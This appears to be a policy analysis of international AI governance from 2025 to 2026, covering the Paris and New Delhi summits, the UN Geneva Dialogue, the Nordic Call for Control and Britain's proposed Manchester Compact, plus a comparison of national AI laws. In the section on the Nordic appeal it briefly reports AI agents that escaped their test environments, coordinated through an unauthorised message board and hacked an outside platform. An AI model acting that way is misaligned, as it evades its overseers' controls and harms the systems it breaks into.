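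The United States gave no official reason for refusing, according to the Law Gazette. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that American officials had insisted on a text that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final version omits existential risk but refers repeatedly to the other two. CSIS adds that the administration reportedly disliked the language on inclusivity and diversity.

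Vice President JD Vance said more about European law. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He offered other countries a partnership, provided that international rules helped the industry grow. He then said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, and criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its data protection law. Redrafting the Paris statement could not have met these objections, because they concerned laws already in force. Von der Leyen spoke next, after Vance had left.

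Britain objected that the statement did too little. A spokesman told the BBC, in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that the government agreed with much of it but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and neglected harder questions about national security. In July Twycross (2025), a government minister, repeated these reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and noted that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. The complaint about security had some basis, because a footnote in the draft of 7 February, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

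### Britain's standing after Paris

Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration on the same day, and few people outside the talks could tell how their reasons differed. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the declaration that the British government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought Britain risked its credibility as a leader on trustworthy AI. The trade body UKAI welcomed the decision, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

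Downing Street insisted the decision "isn't about the US". Its spokesman said the statement did not match British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. Vance had just made opportunity the theme of his speech, so the wording did little to support the denial. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests, more charitably, that Britain may have been defending the Bletchley legacy against a text that neglected it.

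Even if that is right, the refusal weakened Britain as a political go-between, because Britain had joined the United States in rejecting a statement that all 27 EU governments supported. Britain accepted most of the statement and had close ties to both sides, so it was well placed to suggest a compromise, but there is no public sign that it did.

The technical work suffered less. Britain's institute kept working with its American and European counterparts, so officials can apparently keep comparing testing methods while their leaders disagree over a declaration.

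### Whether France could broker from inside the EU

France chaired the summit but did not control what the EU would accept. In December 2024 the EU's member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate the summit's statements on the Union's behalf (Council of the EU, 2025). The Commission took drafts to a working party of national officials three times in January and submitted the final version on 4 February. Two days later every delegation voted to endorse it (Council of the EU, *End of written procedure*, 2025).

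All the other member states had approved the text before the summit opened, so France would have had to reopen it to offer the Americans a substantial concession in Paris. Small changes were still possible. The draft of 7 February included the sentence "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but in the final version the signatories merely take note of discussions in other forums.

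The mapping was the part of the summit most like Singapore's work. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh, representing India, and Verdier, representing France, explain that they chaired a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The group met for seven months to find points of consensus and map the field, from technical standards to safety frameworks. The mapping could have shown where American and European approaches already overlapped, but the summit's signatories did not adopt it.

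France has more influence within the EU. Macron told the summit that "we need these rules for AI to move forward", but he described a European model of AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children. CSIS observes that he left out fundamental rights and safety, which had been central to the Commission's approach since 2020. His emphasis on investment was close to Vance's. But a French president who wants European law to suit Washington better has to argue for that in Brussels, as France did in 2023, so Washington has little reason to treat France as neutral.

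### India's agenda and the New Delhi declaration

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the fourth summit in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Prime Minister Narendra Modi had said in Paris that governance "is not just about managing risks and rivalries" and should also promote innovation for the global good.

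Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes how India organised the agenda under seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, access for disadvantaged people, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, the sharing of AI resources, and economic growth. This fits Tran's account of India as a state that tries to change how others define the problem. A poor country may worry most about being unable to afford AI, and neither the United States nor the European Union had built its policy around that concern.

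The declaration attaches at least one voluntary project to each pillar. The projects include a charter on spreading access to AI and a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. The governments mostly "take note of" these projects, which commits them to nothing. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages.

The organisers delayed publishing the declaration while they sought more signatories. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on the Friday that more than 70 had signed and that "we are just trying to maximize the number", according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 states and two organisations, including the United States and the EU, as well as Britain and China. The total later reached 91, according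 to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*.

| | Paris statement (2025) | New Delhi declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 58 states, the EU, the African Union Commission | 87 states, the EU, the UN's agricultural development fund (embassy list) |
| United States and Britain | Both refused | Both signed |
| United Nations | Support for its AI panel and dialogue | No mention |
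| Human rights | AI should be "human rights based" | No mention |
| Earlier summits | Praise for Bletchley and Seoul | No mention |
| Environment | Sustainable AI; an observatory on energy use | Energy-efficient systems |
| Risk | "Trust and Safety"; threats to reliable information | Security, with "industry-led voluntary measures" |

The declaration comes close to meeting the American conditions that *The Times* had reported in Paris. It does not mention existential risk or the United Nations, and it treats the environment mainly as a question of efficiency. It is unclear whether Washington asked for this. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the "revised" version that EU governments received on 10 February, already had almost the final wording, so any bargaining over these subjects was over by then. India may have left them out from the start because it cared more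 about access and growth.

The EU accepted the result with little visible difficulty. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presents the signature as a step towards stronger global AI governance, then devotes most of its text to recruiting Indian technology workers and promoting European AI. The EU gave up very little by signing, because the declaration did not require it to change the AI Act.

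### Many signatures or strong terms

Critics of the New Delhi text found it too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). Iran and Israel both signed it, as did Russia and Ukraine, which supports the criticism. Governments that far apart can agree on a document only if it requires almost nothing of them, so the American and European signatures are poor evidence that the US and EU positions had moved closer.

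A broad text still gives countries that will mostly buy AI from others some part in the discussion, and this one brought the United States back to a process it had rejected a year earlier. American officials who attend a summit on access to AI may also talk privately about safety. These benefits depend on what governments do next, and the declaration sets no deadlines.

Strong terms among a few parties have worked better than weaker terms among many at least once, when companies published safety frameworks to meet the Seoul deadline. The Council of Europe treaty shows the risk of diluting a text to win an American signature. The Paris statement was as voluntary as the New Delhi declaration, and the United States did not sign it because of its subject matter. France therefore gave up American support without getting firm commitments in return.

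### The United Nations in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries took part, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Dialogue and a new scientific panel grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024. Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that the UN's advantage is legitimacy, since it is the only forum open to every country.

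Before the meeting, the EU had promised to help start the Dialogue by signing the Paris statement. The United States had refused to sign and reportedly wanted no mention of the UN in the statement.

In Geneva, Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired that year. He called for AI firmly based on human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. Costa Rica made a more technical proposal, which Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes as "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Governments would share terminology, make their risk categories and documents comparable, connect their incident-reporting systems, and test models in several languages.

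Costa Rica's list is a sensible place to start. Parts of it already exist, such as the shared terms from the Trade and Technology Council and the Network's multilingual tests. Incident reporting would be the most valuable addition, because American and European deadlines and definitions differ.

Chatham House also reports a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. It expects the arrangement to help mainly countries outside the great-power rivalry, and concedes that the arrangement cannot bind the United States or China. Chatham House sees Britain as well placed to rally middle powers behind common technical standards because of its safety research and its membership of Pax Silica, a technology grouping led by Washington. That membership may reassure American officials, but it makes Britain look less independent to everyone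 else.

The Dialogue's results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. Governments could then start negotiating a legal instrument on AI or end the UN's work on the subject.

### Has the series lost its purpose?

After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the series, so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called Paris a "missed opportunity". Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the summits had existed to build a scientific consensus on the risks of the most advanced AI, improve company safety frameworks and start international cooperation on dangers that cross borders. In Paris, he writes, the organisers all but removed discussion of risk.

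*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) had warned a month earlier that a wider agenda could entangle the summits in general disputes over technology, and that later hosts might lack Britain's expertise. It proposed splitting each summit into two tracks. A core group of countries with advanced AI, together with the leading companies, would discuss cross-border risks and regulatory convergence, while the host ran a broader forum on AI's benefits. A small permanent staff would preserve continuity, and the previous, current and next hosts would plan together. This arrangement could have let France and India pursue their own agendas without displacing the original one.

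Ó hÉigeartaigh would go further and move safety out of the summits. He thinks that putting extreme risks, inclusion and growth into one text produces weak results on all of them. Smaller groups of technical and security experts could work only on the most advanced models, and Washington might accept this because it would not require society-wide regulation. He suggests starting with the British and American institutes and later adding allies through the Network. States on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could widen the discussion.

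Events since then partly support him. Joint testing continued after the quarrel in Paris, and the White House accord of September 2026 is consistent with his prediction that a serious incident could make governments take the risks more seriously. But no middle power brokered that accord, and Washington interrupted Britain's access to American models the same month. A security group built around Britain and the United States could also exclude the EU, so any group meant to bring the United States and the EU together would need the AI Office as a full member.

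Switzerland, the next host, has a chance to combine the two approaches. It will hold the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 with a budget of almost 6 million francs, and Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of preparations, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Rösti has said that he wants all countries to take part and governance to connect better with science and practical use. Oweke sees early signs of a return to safety and security. Switzerland belongs to neither bloc, so unlike France, it will not have to clear its draft with EU governments first.

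### France and India on the five tests

France and India faced a real gap between the United States and the European Union, which Britain and Japan had not faced in 2023. By February 2025 the Trade and Technology Council had stopped meeting, and the American vice president was attacking European laws in front of European leaders.

France could bring Vance to Paris, but it was bound by a position it had agreed with the 26 other EU governments. India, which co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one in New Delhi, was not bound by that position, and both Washington and Brussels were courting it as a partner.

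India used that access to collect signatures. No clause, method or promise can be traced from Washington through New Delhi to Brussels, or in the other direction. The declaration's reliance on voluntary measures matches American policy, but the EU endorsed the declaration without adopting a voluntary approach at home. In the French case, American objections reached the drafters, if *The Times* was right, but most did not change the text.

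Neither summit changed an American or European rule, and neither text required companies to act. The same American administration was in office for both summits, and the New Delhi text left out most of what that administration had objected to in the Paris text. This is a simpler explanation for the different outcomes than Indian diplomacy.

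## Canada, the Nordic appeal and Britain's G20 plan in 2026

In New Delhi, India got the United States and European governments to sign a declaration that required almost nothing of them. By September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, several governments wanted stronger commitments. Finland and Norway wrote a list of demands and recruited like-minded governments, including Canada's. Britain did not sign the list and instead offered to negotiate common standards with all countries, including the United States.

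### Canada's turn towards coalitions

Canada has been trying to bring Washington and European governments together on AI for longer than Britain or Japan. In December 2018 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Macron proposed an international panel of AI experts, modelled on the UN's climate panel. The first Trump administration feared the panel would lead to too much regulation, and for a time the United States was the only G7 country to stay out. It joined in May 2020, when Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, presented membership as a way to counter China.

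The Global Partnership on AI started work a month later. It had 15 founding members, including the United States and the EU, with expert centres in Montreal and Paris and a secretariat at the OECD. Its experts studied subjects such as data governance and the future of work. In 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's AI programme. Canada and France had overcome an American objection, which few later hosts managed, but rivalry with China seems to have influenced Washington more than anything they offered. The partnership wrote no binding rules for the United States or the EU.

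Canada picked an easier subject when it held the G7 presidency in 2025. At Kananaskis in June, the leaders agreed on a statement on AI and prosperity, mostly about helping governments and small firms use AI and meeting AI's demand for energy. Washington and Brussels could both accept the statement because it left their regulations alone. Later that month, President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. After that, Canada would have struggled to convince Brussels that it could resist US pressure on digital rules.

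At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that "middle powers must act together" rather than negotiate alone, and proposed different coalitions for different issues. On AI, he wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the largest cloud companies.

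Carney's plan relies on links among the middle powers to give them bargaining power, whereas a broker benefits from the lack of a link between two other parties. A coalition can have bargaining power without acting as a go-between for Washington and Brussels.

Canada had already begun to build such links. At the Johannesburg G20 summit in November 2025, which the United States boycotted, it formed a technology alliance with India and Australia, according to MIT Sloan ME's *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20*. It signed a memorandum on AI with the European Commission in Montreal that December, and renewed its AI security partnership with Britain in October 2026. The United States is not a party to any of these agreements. Canada has no AI law for its partners to copy because its bill lapsed, so it mainly contributes researchers, diplomatic contacts and a willingness to sign agreements.

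### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland and Norway launched their appeal on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), acknowledges AI's potential benefits but warns of serious risks. It cites recent cases of AI systems that evaded safeguards during tests and gained access to real computer systems. The best-known case was from July. According to an account by the UN's scientific panel on AI, cited in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

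The leaders make three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and evaluators they can trust.
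- UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The demand for testing is the most concrete, but the leaders address it to companies and do not say which government should make testing mandatory. The EU already requires it. Most of the other signatories would need a new law, since Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU that requires developers to have their models evaluated.

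Before the proposed institution could convene anyone, governments would have to agree on the thresholds, which ministers had hoped to do after the Seoul summit but never did. The institution would also have to find out when a developer had crossed one. Most of the leading developers are American, so it would depend for this information on Washington, the companies, or the EU's legal power to demand it.

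### Who signed

By 21 September, leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries had signed the appeal, as had Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister signed separately. The appeal remained open to other leaders. The table shows the position when the appeal was launched.

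| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| The five core middle powers | Canada, Singapore | Britain, Japan, South Korea |
| The EU and its members | European Commission, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain | France and 18 others |
| Other countries | Australia, Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, South Africa, Turkey, United Arab Emirates | Include the United States, China and India |

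The appeal split the Network, whose ten members test models together. Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore signed, while Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States did not. The members agree on how to measure a model's abilities but evidently disagree on whether to require the measurement.

Singapore's signature is the most surprising, because its own AI frameworks are voluntary and it has built its position on working with every regime without preferring one. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong nevertheless signed a call for mandatory testing. He may have judged that a non-binding appeal would do little harm to Singapore's relations with Washington, or the summer's incidents may have changed his government's view.

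France stayed off the list, but on 23 September its foreign minister chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. President Macron had told the General Assembly the day before that countries should be able to audit models themselves instead of relying on a few private companies, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

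### A coalition with the Commission inside it

Twelve of the 20 countries are outside the EU, and several have close ties to the United States. Australia and Canada belong to the Five Eyes, and Norway and Turkey are NATO allies. The leaders justify their demands by citing break-ins, which also worry American officials, and do not mention the AI Act. A request from Australia and the United Arab Emirates as well as the EU is harder to dismiss as European overreach.

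The content of the Nordic appeal still favours the European side. The leaders want mandatory testing, whereas the American order of June 2026 asks developers for access and expressly rules out licensing. They also want to explore creating a new international institution. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said on 1 September that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Finland and Norway published their text three weeks later and can hardly have expected the United States to sign it.

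In Goddard's terms, this is mobilisation, and it could make the two regimes diverge further. It may also be useful pressure. American developers want to sell in Germany, Canada and Australia, so if several large markets required the same evaluation, companies might adopt it everywhere, regardless of the US government's view. Company practice would then converge through market power, much like the Brussels Effect, without needing a broker.

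A member of a coalition can also act as a broker. Australia carried messages between Washington and Brussels in the 1980s while leading the Cairns Group of farm exporters. Canada or Norway could try the same, but neither has publicly taken a version of the appeal to Washington and returned with American terms.

The appeal clearly passes only the first of the five tests for a broker. It passes that one because the gap between the two sides was wide and their ministers no longer had a regular forum. As a group, the signatories have much better access to Brussels than to Washington. Neither side has demonstrably adopted a clause from the other since the appeal. Eight days after its launch, American developers signed the White House accord, which, like the appeal, calls for outside evaluators. The White House had reason to dislike the appeal, so the accord more likely resulted from the run of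 incidents that prompted both texts.

### Burnham's offer

Andy Burnham became British prime minister in July 2026. On the eve of his first speech to the General Assembly, he told reporters that Britain was "uniquely positioned" to lead on AI because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham also cited the expertise of the AI Security Institute and planned to assure Trump that Britain's approach would be measured. Burnham said he did not want to be a "doom-monger".

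Burnham spoke at the UN General Assembly on the evening of 22 September. "We must also find new ways to bring countries together," he says in the official transcript, *PM speech at UNGA* (2026). He offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* quotes his case for Britain, which began with "We are America's closest ally." He also cited deep ties with the EU and work with China, India and Brazil. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian report on the speech, adds that he listed Britain's membership of the Security Council, the Commonwealth and CPTPP, a trade pact of mainly Pacific countries.

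These claims all concern access. Burnham said less about what Britain could offer the United States or the EU in return for a concession. He said he would bring forward new laws if the British people needed protection, according to Newsroom America's *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (2026).

In the same speech he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure. The Prime Minister's Office (*Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*, 2026) describes it as joint work on AI and autonomy between the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the American Department of War's digital and AI office. The two bodies will develop systems that can work together, building on AUKUS, the submarine and technology pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. The week before, Britain and the United States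 had fired a torpedo from an uncrewed submarine for the first time.

### What Washington has said

A few hours before Burnham made his offer, Trump had promised the same assembly that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and had dismissed international control of it as a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times. The next day, Trump's science adviser, Kratsios, who had brought the United States into the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In November, Trump repeated his position while President Xi Jinping was calling for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

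Taken literally, these statements are about control through schemes, oversight bodies and governance, and do not rule out common test methods or an agreed format for reporting incidents. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the administration will accept specific arrangements even with its main rival. But it reached that deal bilaterally, and could do the same with Brussels.

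American treatment of Britain was not encouraging either. In the month of the speech, the White House interrupted the supply of new models to the AI Security Institute, whose expertise was central to Burnham's claim.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham named and outlined his plan on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament. He wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, named after the city that will host their summit in November 2027. He said his discussions with the institute and the heads of AI companies suggested that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier.

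The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four "guardrails" for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public know about the risks, and developers are open about them and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

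The second and third overlap with the Nordic appeal, but Britain has softened the terms. The table compares the two plans with current US and EU policy.

| | Call for Control | Manchester Compact plan | US federal policy | EU rules for the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Mandatory testing before release; independent evaluators with enough access | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Voluntary access for the government; the White House accord calls for outside evaluators | Mandatory testing; outside evaluators in most cases under the Code of Practice |
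| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Developers report quickly | No general duty to report | Developers must report serious ones |
| New international body | Explore creating one | Not among the guardrails | Opposed to new oversight bodies | None in the AI Act, but the Commission signed the Call |

Britain's version leaves out the word "mandatory" and the international institution, the two points most certain to lose American support. A European statute and an American voluntary accord could both satisfy what remains. The G7 reached agreement on the Hiroshima code in the same way, and Britain's version shares its weakness, which is that a government can sign without changing anything. The guardrail on human control describes a result but does not specify what a developer must do to achieve it.

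Technical standards could fill gaps in the guardrails. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026, where the United States hands over the presidency. If the standards specified what an incident report must contain, for instance, the AI Office and California could each ask for the same document under their own laws. Burnham has also offered the institute's help to other governments, and the British budget added £500 million for cyber defences, protecting public services and testing frontier AI.

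Burnham's model is the G20's response to the financial crisis. Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, used the position to strengthen financial regulation, according to a Politico analysis summarized in Greek in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). At their London summit in April 2009, G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators but cannot bind them. A similar arrangement for AI, with common standards and separate national laws, would suit Washington and Brussels well enough. But the American government, which was in the middle of the crisis in 2009 and wanted other countries to act with it, is asking the G20 in 2026 not to build a comparable body for AI.

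According to Enikos, Politico also reports divisions within the British government, a tight timetable and warnings from technology companies. The headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". If Washington refuses to join and Britain goes ahead with whoever agrees, the compact will resemble the Nordic appeal and have many of the same signatories. G20 leaders adopted their Johannesburg declaration without the United States, so this could also happen in Manchester. A compact without the United States would give Britain a summit text but would not connect American rules to European ones.

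### Can an ally of Washington be a go-between?

Critics of Burnham's claim can cite the Council on Foreign Relations' argument about South Korea that a broker must be independent, or at least look it. Britain does not look independent, because it announced a defence partnership with one party in the same speech as its offer to mediate. It had already raised this doubt in Paris, when it and the United States both refused to sign on the same day.

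The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a biased mediator can be more believable than a neutral one. A neutral mediator who wants a settlement above all has a reason to tell each side that the other will not give way, whether or not this is true. A mediator who favours one side has less reason to mislead it, so that side can believe the mediator even when the message is unwelcome. On this argument, Britain is well placed to tell Washington that Brussels will not drop its rules on the most powerful models, but less well placed to tell Brussels what Washington would never accept.

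The defence partnership also has no bearing on the rules in dispute, because it joins two military offices and the AI Act does not cover military uses. Britain's dependence on the United States is the greater problem. Its institute needs American models and its defence needs American cooperation, and Washington has already shown that it can interrupt access to the models. A country friendly with one side can still be a broker, but Brussels has to believe that Britain would bring Washington an unwelcome proposal.

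Burnham has prioritised an international agreement over a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This keeps Britain uncommitted to either the binding European model or the voluntary American one, which is useful for a mediator. However, an American refusal could delay British legislation, and Britain will enter the talks without a working law to show. Members of Parliament are already pressing for stronger oversight at home.

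Britain has a gap to fill between the United States and the European Union, and it has better access to both than the Nordic coalition does. As of early December 2026, however, Britain had not carried a proposal from one side to the other, and its plan had not changed any American or European rule. The Commission was also seeking a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, so Brussels may support Burnham's effort or put its own case directly to Washington. If American policy shifts before the Manchester summit, the new Congress or another serious incident could be the reason, so Britain would need dated drafts to show that it contributed.

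## How far the rules have converged, and what else explains it

No country can be credited with bringing American and European AI rules closer until someone measures how similar AI rules have become. The best attempt so far is an August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues, which covers the EU and nineteen middle powers but not American law. It can therefore show what the middle powers had to offer the United States and the EU, but not how far apart the two still are.

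### Twenty jurisdictions and four kinds of rule

The sample consists of the EU, Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Five researchers searched these jurisdictions' official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites in June and July 2026. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI or a part of it, such as generative AI.

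They then split these documents into provisions, usually one per section. For each provision they recorded who has to act, how strong the wording is and whether the document is legally binding. When a complete search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. The table shows the four areas they looked at.

| Area | What counts | A main result |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | Assessing risks to a whole sector or society | Fewer than a quarter of the provisions require anyone to send the results to an authority |
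| Evaluation and verification | Testing a model or system, or checking claims about it | 136 provisions, of which six are in binding law |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | Bans on uses, capabilities or outcomes, and ways to detect a breach | 127 prohibitions, of which 56 percent do not mention detection |
| Serious incident reporting | Notifying someone after serious harm | 27 provisions, of which three set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

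Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, and eleven have provisions in all four. Both counts include EU law that applies directly in France and Germany, and the sixteen include Chile, which has only a bill. Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those 85.

South Korea may be a partial exception to the finding that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues elsewhere list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation duty that applies to developers.

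The study has limits besides the missing American law. It covers only July 2026, so rules that look alike then may have been equally alike for years. It excludes companies' voluntary commitments, where the Seoul summit had its clearest effect. Schwab and colleagues also acknowledge that the EU's complete coverage is partly a result of their method, because they based their four areas on the AI Act, the OECD's work and the Hiroshima Process.

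Legal form can also mislead about how binding a rule is in practice. None of Japan's 25 provisions is in binding law, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey".

Even so, the results make it unlikely that Washington and Brussels will converge by moving towards a legal model shared by the middle powers, because the middle powers don't have one. Only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold or an official designation to decide which models their rules cover. In the other fifteen jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI or something like it, a developer has to work out whether a verbal description fits its model. These descriptions differ, and they are harder for governments to negotiate over than a number would be.

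### What South Korea, Japan and Canada borrowed

South Korea's AI Basic Act comes closest to combining European and American ideas. The National Assembly merged about twenty bills into the act and passed it in December 2024. It took effect on 22 January 2026. Tech Policy Press's *South Korea May Regret Being First With New AI Law* suggests that the country caught the "AI safety bug" by hosting the Seoul summit. The summit may have sped up the legislation, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* traces the effort to a 2021 bill.

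The main category in South Korea's AI Basic Act, "high-impact AI", resembles the EU's high-risk class. Its listed uses, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), include hiring, loans, student assessment, medical devices and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. Companies that provide such systems must manage risks, plan how to explain results, arrange human oversight and keep records. Andrews, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, sees European influence in the risk classes and in the rules on oversight, record-keeping and transparency.

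Korea's AI law is much lighter than the EU's. It bans no uses of AI, and its highest fine is 30 million won, about $21,000, while the EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover. Korea also takes its own approach to assessing how high-impact systems affect fundamental rights. Companies do not have to carry out these assessments, but public agencies must give priority to products that have undergone one.

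Companies cannot simply reuse their EU classification in South Korea. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that the law distinguishes businesses that develop AI from those that build it into products or services, and that these categories do not correspond to the EU's "providers" and "deployers".

South Korea's compute threshold is the clearest parallel with American rules. Its strictest class covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure used in President Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 53. The match suggests American influence but does not prove it. To fall into the South Korean class, a model must also be state of the art and pose a severe enough risk. These extra criteria are a sensible precaution because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains, a threshold works only if regulators can measure training compute reliably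 and if it separates dangerous models from others. Developers of models in this class must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the science ministry.

The EU's lower threshold still covers models that fall outside both Korea's strictest class and California's frontier rules, such as one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

Japan borrowed less. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025), its AI Promotion Act has no risk classes, bans or fines, and applies mainly to companies in Japan. The act sets up a strategy office under the prime minister, calls for guidelines that match international standards, and requires businesses to cooperate with the government, with bad publicity as the only sanction. It resembles American federal policy in relying on cooperation, but Japan was already governing AI through guidance and did not need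 to learn the approach from the United States.

Canada made the most deliberate attempt to make its rules fit both sides. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022, would have imposed duties on "high-impact" systems, and ministers later proposed separate duties for general-purpose ones. The government said it wanted the bill to be compatible with both the EU's AI Act and the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues not to expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is commercialisation. The expert added that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

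| | South Korea | Japan | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Passed in May 2025 | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Systems with special duties | High-impact, generative and the most compute-intensive AI | None | High-impact; general-purpose under later proposals |
| European features | Risk classes, human oversight, record-keeping, labels | Few | Risk-based duties designed to fit the AI Act |
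| American features | Threshold of 10^26 operations | Reliance on voluntary cooperation, probably not borrowed | Intended fit with NIST's framework |

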